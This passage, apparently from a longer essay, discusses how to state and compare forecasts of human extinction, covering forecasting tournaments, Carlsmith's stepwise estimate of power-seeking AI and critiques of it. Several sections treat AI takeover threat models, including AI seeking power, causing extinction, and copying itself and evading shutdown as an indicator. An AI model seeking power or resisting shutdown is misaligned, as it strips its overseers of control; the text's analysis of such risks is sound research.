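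The last people might still want children to carry on what they had started. In Handfield's model, suppose they would gain 10 points from having successors, but the successors' own lives would be worth −30. They would have a selfish reason to continue, even though on a total view this would make the world 20 points worse. He thinks they might need great moral courage to recognise that it was time to stop.

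Handfield's argument does not support ending humanity now. He accepts that even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, later generations would probably have some chance of flourishing, and that people should keep an open mind about it. The conflict he describes arises only when people can be confident that conditions will never improve and they cannot make their successors' lives bearable, for example by having fewer children and leaving more of the remaining energy to each.

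## What estimates for a century or a millennium add

If people think a later extinction would be better than an earlier one, knowing that humanity will go extinct eventually doesn't help them choose between policies. The claim also gives no date, so it can't turn out to be wrong, whereas a prediction of extinction before 2030 will have failed if anyone is alive on New Year's Day 2030.

Most estimates give a probability, and a single outcome can't refute a probability between zero and one. But when an estimate has a date, the outcome can still be evidence for or against it. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 95% and another puts it at 1%. Survival would be about 20 times as likely if the second person is right, so people in 2100 would have good reason to prefer that estimate. If the first person had said 20%, survival would favour the second estimate by a factor of only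 1.24. That would settle very little, as is true of humanity's survival since 1945.

### Two policies at different horizons

Suppose the risk of extinction would stay constant at 1% per century under one policy and 0.1% under another. How different the policies look depends on the time horizon.

| Horizon | Cumulative risk at 1% per century | Cumulative risk at 0.1% per century | Difference in percentage points |
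|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 years | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 |
| 10,000 years | 63.4% | 9.5% | 53.9 |
| 25,000 years | 91.9% | 22.1% | 69.8 |
| 100,000 years | 99.996% | 63.2% | 36.8 |
| 1 million years | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.005 |

Humanity seems equally unlikely to survive a million years under the two policies, but it would last 10,000 years on average under the first and 100,000 under the second.

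The gap is widest at about 25,000 years, but nobody knows whether a policy adopted today would still affect the risk of extinction then, so that isn't necessarily the best horizon for a decision. Over a century, the gap is less than one percentage point, but the first policy is still ten times as dangerous as the second, and people have far better evidence about the next century than about the next 25,000 years.

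A single end date can also mislead. A policy that moved extinction from 2099 to 2101 would look like a complete success to anyone who counted only the risk before 2100. Asking the same people about several dates helps, because their answers show whether they expect the yearly risk to rise or fall. A forecast for 2100 also covers a shrinking period, 78 years in 2022 and 74 now, so someone who has said 1% throughout has slightly raised their estimate of the yearly risk, perhaps without meaning to.

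### Dated thresholds in conservation

Conservation biologists have the same problem with other species. All of them will die out eventually, so that fact can't show which ones need help first. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, gets round this by attaching a period to each probability. A species qualifies as threatened under the list's Criterion E if its risk of extinction in the wild reaches one of these thresholds:

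| Category | Probability of extinction | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Critically endangered | At least 50% | 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer |
| Endangered | At least 20% | 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer |
| Vulnerable | At least 10% | 100 years |

No period can exceed 100 years. Generations matter because a mouse population can collapse or recover in a few years, while an elephant population changes slowly. For a short-lived species, the thresholds correspond to constant risks of about 6.7%, 1.1% and 0.11% a year. The highest probability in the table is only five times the lowest, but the corresponding yearly risk is more than 60 times as high.

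Criterion E requires a quantitative analysis, typically a model of births, deaths and threats to the population. Biologists seldom have enough data for one, so they classify most species by other criteria, such as how fast their numbers are falling. By those criteria, the IUCN lists *Homo sapiens* as a species of least concern. But counting people is little help in estimating the danger from a technology that has never killed anyone, so estimates of that danger have mostly come from asking people what they think.

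### The 2022 tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on the subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's summary, written with Rose Hadshar, the 169 participants were split fairly evenly between superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. For the AI questions, a world population below 5,000 counted as extinction. Manifold's definition is stricter, because a single survivor is enough for the answer "no".

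The experts put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These pairs are easy to confuse. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, gave the first pair correctly to Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), but later in the same interview cited 6% and 1% as the figures for AI.

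The two groups' estimates were closer for disasters that leave survivors. Experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 9%, that at least a tenth of the world's population would die within some five-year period by 2100. In both groups' estimates, most of that risk therefore came from disasters that would not cause extinction.

Participants also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050. These are the median answers:

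| Cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Natural disasters (superforecasters) | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| All causes (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The estimates for the three dates give a rough idea of when each group thought AI would be most dangerous. The experts' figures imply that the yearly risk falls from about 0.054% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.038% between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' figures imply that it rises over the same periods, from 0.0015% to 0.007%. These rates are approximate because the median forecaster at one date may not be the median forecaster at another, but they suggest that the two groups disagreed about the timing of the danger as well as its size.

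The figure for natural disasters is equivalent to about 1 in 1.8 million a year, close to estimates based on fossils and humanity's own survival. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check because many participants probably knew of the same evidence.

The superforecasters' median estimates for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered and natural diseases, and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, and forecasters may sensibly allow for unlisted dangers. But Karger warned that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very low probabilities from people, so the true figures could be well above or below these.

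Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Twenty-two people and a thousand years

Some critics of the tournament thought the participants hadn't really understood each other. So in April and May 2023, the institute brought together a smaller group for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result. Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11 were researchers concerned about AI, whom the organisers expected to put the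 risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. They also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Several people in the concerned group said that governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously, so even this small convergence was partly due to events outside the project. Final answers also varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned.

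"Existential catastrophe" had a narrower meaning here than it has for Greaves or Ord. It covered extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The collapse only had to begin before 2100. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after realising that a disaster this century would count even if it led to extinction in 2220, and then lowered it to 0.2%. The wording of an end date can therefore make a large difference to a small estimate.

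At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about the next thousand years. This time the groups nearly agreed: the concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Karger took this to mean that both groups are worried about AI and disagree most about when it will become dangerous. 80,000 Hours introduced the finding in its newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) by saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

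### What the thousand-year figures measure

That summary is fair as long as "catastrophe" isn't taken to mean extinction. When the researchers extended the horizon, they also broadened the range of outcomes counted. The 40% and 30% estimates include cases in which AI halves the human population, or in which people survive but are miserable. "Miserable" here means that the median country scores below 4 out of 10 on a survey of how people rate their lives, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

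An appendix separates the outcomes, but only for the period to 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI or its users halve the population, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low wellbeing, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
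| Very low wellbeing that people did not intend | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of these | 35% | 7.6% |

Extinction accounts for about 15.5 percentage points of the concerned group's risk. That is high enough to class humans as a vulnerable species under the Red List's threshold, although the Red List does not accept opinions as evidence. For the sceptics, extinction accounts for about 0.06 of 7.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the harm they foresaw by 2100 would leave most people alive.

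Measured as a ratio, most of the agreement comes from widening the outcome beyond extinction. The concerned group's estimate of extinction risk by 2100 is roughly 260 times the sceptics'. Including the other harms reduces the ratio to 4.6, and extending the horizon to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from about 15 to 27 when the outcome widens, then shrinks to 10 when the horizon lengthens. The 20%, 0.12%, 40% and 30% figures alone don't show how much each change contributed.

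The researchers didn't ask about extinction alone after 2100, so we can't tell from the collaboration whether the groups would agree about that risk over a thousand years. The closest evidence is a survey after the 2022 tournament, in which both groups estimated the risk of human extinction, assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts gave 6% and 7%. Adding a century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts', which supports Karger's reading. But the experts' estimate for 2200 was more than twice the superforecasters', and the survey covered only about two centuries, far less than a thousand years.

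Other answers in the collaboration also suggest that the groups disagreed about timing. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They differed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". One sceptic, anonymised as James, said that their view of extinction risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

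Still, timing is only one of the causes Rosenberg and colleagues identify. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that required killing everyone, and thought people in remote places would remain hard to reach. These doubts don't depend on a date. A sceptic who expects powerful AI in 2090 but thinks it would have no reason to kill anyone wouldn't worry much more about extinction if the horizon were 3023.

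A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post about the project had the opposite worry, that the emphasis on extinction made people with similar fears seem to disagree more than they did. The commenter largely shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Someone with those views would seem fairly sceptical when asked about extinction but very concerned when asked about disaster.

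### Converting one horizon into another

A constant risk of 3.5% per century gives a risk of about 30% over ten centuries, since 0.965¹⁰ is about 0.70. The sceptics clearly didn't think the risk was constant. They gave separate probabilities for three periods, and the last two columns below convert these to a rate per century, given that no such harm has happened earlier.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics | Concerned, per century | Sceptics, per century |
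|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 43% | 10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 4.6% | 13% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 3.4% |

Applying the average of 3.5% to the present century would understate the sceptics' estimate by almost two-thirds. Conversely, if the 7.6% risk before 2100 continued at the same rate, it would reach 64% within a thousand years, about twice their estimate for that period.

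Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as spreading the risk more evenly over the thousand years. The sceptics do so compared with the concerned group, but their estimated risk per century still peaks in the 22nd century and then falls by about three-quarters. The concerned group's answers fit a time of perils much better, with the risk of severe harm falling about 200-fold. If extinction risk followed the same pattern, the concerned group's views about the far future would give them a further reason to act now. The sceptics would have a weaker reason, because they see less danger now and more later.

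With only 11 people in each group, the figures in the same table are imprecise. The sceptics' three figures add up to 39.6%, almost the same as the concerned group's 39%. The 30% comes from a separate question, in which the median sceptic gave a 70% chance that none of the harms would happen. The two groups differ by about ten points or almost nothing, depending on which of the sceptics' answers one uses.

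Estimates of extinction from all causes are also hard to compare until they share a period. John Leslie, one of the originators of the doomsday argument, suggested in *The End of the World* (1996) that humanity had perhaps a 70% chance of surviving the next five centuries. A 30% risk sounds far more alarming than the 6% that the tournament's experts gave for 2100, but over a century they are almost the same:

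| Estimate of extinction from all causes | As stated | Per century, if constant | Over 1,000 years, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% in 500 years | 6.9% | 51% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% by 2100 | 7.6% | 55% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | 1.3% | 12% |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | 1% by 2100 | 1.3% | 13% |

None of these people endorsed the figures in the last column. Leslie's estimate, like the others, was a judgement, and it mixed evidence about particular dangers with the doomsday argument, which many philosophers reject. The agreement between his 1996 estimate and the experts' 2022 estimate is therefore weak evidence that either was right, especially since the experts attributed about half of their total to AI.

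Estimates for single causes vary much more. The figures Hadshar collected for extinction from AI include 0.0005% by 2120 and Ord's 10% for the same period, though Ord's estimate covers existential catastrophe more broadly. Differences in dates or definitions are unlikely to explain a 20,000-fold gap.

### How the forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 near-term questions in the tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the short-term results don't show which group to believe about 2100.

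A follow-up article, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compared people's forecasts with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. The rules did well, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The median probably did slightly better than assuming no change, though the evidence was weak, and did not beat assuming that trends would continue.

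The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. A correlation would have been hard to interpret anyway. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen should do well on three-year questions, and would also give a low probability of extinction. They would be just as confident, and wrong, if extinction were coming.

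One of the clearest failures concerned when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters predicted 2035 and experts 2030, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Many sceptics in the collaboration relied on AI taking longer to develop than the concerned group expected, so this result should weaken one of their arguments. It has much less bearing on whether AI would want to kill everyone or could do so.

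Older studies of forecasting also cover periods much shorter than a century. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, note that their advantage shrank considerably on questions more than a year ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a more encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years. On some political questions, experts did better than simple extrapolation from base rates, although they were much less accurate than over two years. A forecast made in 2022 for 2100 covers about three times that 25-year period, and a forecast for a millennium covers 40 times.

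### Whether anyone can calibrate a forecast for a millennium

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many outcomes, especially for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters and none of them happens. That would occur 37% of the time if the forecaster were right, and 90% of the time if the true chance were 0.1%. A hundred results would therefore be only modest evidence that the forecasts were ten times too high. Forecasts of human extinction can be checked against one result at most.

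In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, a data scientist discussing Ord's estimate distinguishes calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to rank outcomes correctly. Ord might be right that AI is more dangerous than asteroids even if both of his numbers are wrong. A correct ranking would be enough to decide which danger deserves attention first, provided people could do something about it, but not how much to spend.

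Estimates can differ widely even when there is relevant data. The article contrasts Ord's estimate of a 1 in a million chance of extinction by an asteroid in the next century with a French scientist's estimate of 1 in 300 million, based on impacts on the moon. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk of a pandemic starting from research on modified flu viruses. Both estimates used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

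Rewarding good forecasters works for elections but not for extinction, because a market can't pay people who correctly predict extinction. Anyone who cares only about winning should therefore bet on survival, whatever they believe. Beard and colleagues note that Metaculus simply asks its users to answer the extinction question in good faith. They also mention a proposal for a market in something useful in a catastrophe, such as access to survival shelters. That might reveal how much people fear a disaster with survivors, but not how much they fear extinction, since a place in a shelter is worth nothing if everybody dies.

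Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because accuracy feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. To address this, the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*. On questions beyond 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also guessed what other superforecasters and experts would say, and the organisers rewarded the most accurate guesses.

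The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for experts (3% for all AI experts) and 0.088% for superforecasters (0.38% for all superforecasters). This is weak evidence that the most perceptive people see less danger, because the top fifth included only five AI experts, and superforecasters scored better mainly by predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The scores measure how well people know what others believe, and nobody has shown that people who know this are better at predicting what will happen by 2100.

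A single percentage also doesn't show how little evidence lies behind it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. In an example from Beard and colleagues, someone might think that human adaptability supports a 30% probability of surviving the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability of not surviving. The remaining 60% is uncommitted, because the evidence doesn't favour either outcome. On that evidence alone, the risk of extinction could be anywhere between 10% and 70%. This range seems a more honest description of what anyone knows about the year 3000 than a single figure of 30%, though it is much harder to use in a decision.

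Probably nobody can calibrate a forecast for a millennium the way weather forecasters calibrate forecasts of rain. A forecaster in the year 1000 would have known of no human invention that could kill everyone, and people today may be missing something equally important. Forecasts for a century are easier to calibrate, but still hard. Some of the relevant technologies already exist, and people can check predictions about their development every few years, although those checks provide little evidence about extinction itself.

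Long forecasts are more useful as a record of what people believe. The sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, which could have been read as confidence that AI was safe until the collaboration asked about the next thousand years. Their other answers showed that they didn't have that confidence. A follow-up question about extinction alone would be easy to ask and much more informative. If the 0.12% risk continued at the same rate, it would reach about 1.5% by 3023. A sceptic who gave a figure close to that for extinction would probably expect the danger to stay low, while one who said 20% would expect it to become far greater after 2100.

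## Estimates that depend on an event or a choice

If an estimate has an end date and a stated condition, readers know which years it covers and what the forecaster assumed about those years.

The condition can be survival to a date. The superforecasters' survey answers of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200 imply a risk of about 2% for the 22nd century, given survival to its start. The condition can also be an event, such as the start of a war, the invention of a weapon or, in the same survey, the arrival of AI able to replace human labour. These estimates help people decide what to watch for. A third kind of condition is a choice, such as signing a treaty. The earlier calculations about delaying advanced technology compared the risk if people wait with the risk if they go ahead.

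Conditional estimates have to fit together with the overall one. If a list of scenarios covers every possibility and no two overlap, the overall risk is the sum of each scenario's probability times the risk within it. With two scenarios, A and B,

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(extinction | A) + P(B) × P(extinction | B).

Suppose three people all think there is a 50% chance that somebody will build a certain powerful technology this century. A ban would cut that chance to 20%. Their views are invented:

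| | Risk with the technology | Risk without it | Overall risk now | Overall risk under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 19% | 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Ben | 1% | 19% | 10% | 15.4% |
| Clara | 39% | 21% | 30% | 24.6% |

Anna fears the technology, while Ben fears doing without it, perhaps because he thinks it would stop engineered plagues. Although they give the same overall figure, Anna wants the ban and Ben would prefer a subsidy. If they had money to halve the risk in one of the two scenarios, Anna would spend it on making the technology safer, which would cut her estimate of the overall risk by 4.75 percentage points. That would cut Ben's estimate by only 0.25 points, so he would spend the money on other dangers.

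Clara's estimate of the risk of extinction is three times Anna's, but both estimate that the ban would lower the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because they agree that the technology adds 18 points to it.

### Carlsmith's six steps

A forecaster can also estimate the probability of each step on one path to disaster, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for the danger that AI systems take power from people. He chose 2070 as his end date partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

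The systems Carlsmith had in mind make and carry out plans, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and have fairly accurate models of what power over people would achieve. The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assess the same steps, and Carlsmith published their answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

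| Step, by 2070, given the steps above it | Carlsmith | All steps so far | Superforecasters | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
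| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Multiplying is correct even though the steps influence one another, as with survival over successive periods. The result is a risk of existential catastrophe, not extinction, since people could lose all power and still be alive.

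A chain lets readers drop the steps they regard as settled. Someone who is sure that such systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. If they are also sure about the incentives, it rises to 9.9%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that skip one of the steps. He tried high and low values for every step and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

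In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note about the change gives no new figures for the steps, but he told a critic in the comments that he was thinking of revising the fifth, because a world in which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. Raising that step from 40% to 80% alone would double the total.

Critics can also dispute a single step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for this kind of catastrophe relies on a strong version of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same useful means, such as resources and staying switched on, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. A reader who agreed might cut the fourth step to a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, which would lower the total to about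 0.5%.

### Do many steps make the answer too low?

The critic in that exchange, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low and that the method was partly responsible. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about 50%. Whatever the subject, multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between these results.

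This criticism is usually called the *multiple-stage fallacy*, though the multiplication is valid and the mistake is in the numbers people multiply. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%, but the true chance of all three is 36.5%. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the correct figures to multiply are 50%, 82% and 89%. People who underestimate how much the first step would teach them will choose figures too close to 50% for the later steps.

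Soares also pointed out that the result depends on which outcome is broken into steps. He imagined an argument that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone who assigned these steps probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give survival a 22.5% chance. Those were not his own numbers, but they look just as moderate as Carlsmith's.

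Carlsmith anticipated some of this. His report lists the failure to update on earlier steps as a possible bias, and its appendix gives a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. That is a weak test, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. His better reply is that some predictions do require many things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, the right response is to multiply the probabilities, and compressing the prediction into one step would only hide how unlikely it is. So the number of steps alone cannot show that an estimate is too low. That depends on whether the steps are necessary and whether the later probabilities are high enough given the earlier ones.

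Soares also tested himself, and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe came to 77% with three steps and 69% with six. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the bias. That seems right, but eight points is far too little to explain the gap of more than 70 points between him and Carlsmith. They also disagreed about the world, including whether smaller AI disasters would frighten people into acting in time. Soares thought they would not, since even the coronavirus pandemic had not led governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he expected research bans and intense international cooperation if an AI tried to kill everyone and managed to kill 50 million people. Soares accepted that such a response might happen, but doubted that any AI could kill 50 million people without being able to kill everyone.

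*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, which can occur when people divide a disaster into many alternative routes and give each too high a probability. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. Someone who cautiously gives each route 5% will arrive at 40%.

The superforecasters' answers are some evidence that multiplying estimates for each step of an argument gives a biased result. When asked for the probability of the whole argument, they said 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. But part of the gap could come from combining medians, as with the tournament's figures for separate causes.

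Their answers are more useful for showing where they disagreed with Carlsmith. Their total was lower than his, at 1% compared with 5%, even though they were more pessimistic about each of the first three steps, including when AI would arrive and how hard it would be to control. Those steps together had a 42% chance on their figures and 21% on his. Given those steps, they put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They were more confident that society could contain a failure, and they had some doubt about whether losing power to AI would be so bad, which is partly an ethical question. Evidence that AI was getting harder to control would therefore not have changed their estimate much.

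They also gave a 6% chance that AI that had escaped human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in general, arrived by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by then at 40%, so this scenario adds 2.4 percentage points to their overall risk. A later arrival would add more, but the survey had no question about that risk.

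### What an indicator is worth

Two people who disagree about extinction by 2100 can still look for evidence that will arrive much sooner. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration spent much of their time looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of existential catastrophe. A question's *value of information* measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate.

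Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. An indicator has a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The scenario rule holds:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

It must hold for anyone whose estimates are consistent. People who are certain that next year's evidence will make them more worried should already be more worried.

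This indicator would usually move the participant's estimate by less than five percentage points, even though it looks powerful. It removes about 5% of the participant's uncertainty about the outcome, measured by entropy, the standard measure in information theory. For a sceptic at 1%, a comparable indicator would raise the estimate to 3.37% or lower it to 0.41%, removing about 9% of the uncertainty. At least half the people in each group had a question roughly this good. The better indicators were therefore useful, but they left more than 90% of the uncertainty in place.

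A question can have a low value of information even if one answer would greatly change an estimate. One of the strongest indicators was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that such a finding would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But the far more likely outcome, no such finding, would have lowered it only to 0.09%, so the average size of the change they expected was about 0.02 percentage points.

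The same question was the best one for bringing the two groups' estimates closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

Each person expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so any narrowing they expect from such a question must come from the other person. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk of extinction at 20% and thinks a dangerous finding is as likely as not. They would move to 30% if it appeared and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives the finding a 1% chance. They would move to 1% if it appeared and 0.09% if it didn't. The sceptic therefore expects the concerned person to come down to about 10%, which would halve the gap, while the concerned person expects the gap to narrow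 by less than half a point. Agreeing on a test in advance is still useful, because at least one of them is wrong about how it will turn out.

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were about whether researchers were learning to control AI, and the sceptics' were about lethal new technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group found the much-debated near-term economic effects of AI very informative about the risk of catastrophe.

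### Conditional trees

Good indicators are hard to think of, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find them systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023 it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, asking which events would change their minds about extinction from AI by 2100, and which earlier events would change their minds about whether those would happen. The interviews produced 75 questions, arranged in trees whose branches are the possible answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of extinction given each answer. On average, the tree questions that would have an answer in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

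Being nine times as informative is a big improvement, and it suggests that popular questions are a poor guide to what matters. But the panel had only eight people, and a question nine times as informative as a nearly useless one may still not be very informative.

Anyone can now try the method. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 with each of the four most informative indicators. For each of these *conditional pairs*, a forecaster gives one probability if the indicator occurs and another if it doesn't, as *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* explains.

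In 2025, the forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposed another use for such questions. One person can take another's whole breakdown of the problem and fill in new probabilities, instead of comparing how much each of them cares about each indicator. This helps because correcting somebody else's model is easier than inventing one. The superforecasters had done much the same with Carlsmith's steps, which revealed a disagreement that the totals had hidden. The method works less well if the person filling in the probabilities would never have divided the problem that way.

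### Observing a policy and choosing it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists forecasts conditional on policies among the institute's work, as a way to find the most promising policies. But the gap between the risk forecast with a policy and without it can be much larger or smaller than the policy's effect on risk, because governments don't adopt policies at random.

Suppose the world is either calm or alarming, and that pausing development of some technology would halve the risk of extinction in both cases.

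| | Calm (70% likely) | Alarming (30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments agree to a pause | 10% | 80% |
| Risk without a pause | 1% | 20% |
| Risk with a pause | 0.5% | 10% |

The risk would be 6.7% if governments never paused and 3.35% if they always did, so pausing halves it. Someone who learned only whether there had been a pause should put the risk at 7.9% if there had, because the world was probably alarming, and at 2.7% if there hadn't. Both estimates are correct, but a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that pausing triples the danger.

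The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose a pause has no effect on the risk, but careful countries are more likely to agree to one. There is a 50% chance that countries are careful, in which case the risk is 2% and the chance of a pause is 80%. Otherwise they are careless, the risk is 10% and the chance of a pause is 20%. The risk is then 3.6% given a pause and 8.4% without one, so the pause appears to cut the risk by more than half.

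Statisticians call this confounding. Forecasters can avoid it by giving separate estimates for calm and alarming worlds, or by imagining that a lottery decides whether the pause goes ahead. Confounding is less of a problem for a government that already knows which kind of world it is in. In an alarming world, it would compare 20% with 10%.

Indicators have the same weakness if people treat them as things to change. Concerned participants in the collaboration would have revised their estimates sharply if two major powers had gone to war by 2030. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that war might speed up investment in AI, and that the question might also reflect beliefs about how unstable the world is. Preventing the war would prevent any extra investment it would have caused, but the instability might remain. The METR question is a clearer case, because a finding that AI can evade shutdown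 would be very bad news, but forbidding METR to investigate would not make anyone safer.

### Forecasts that never face a test

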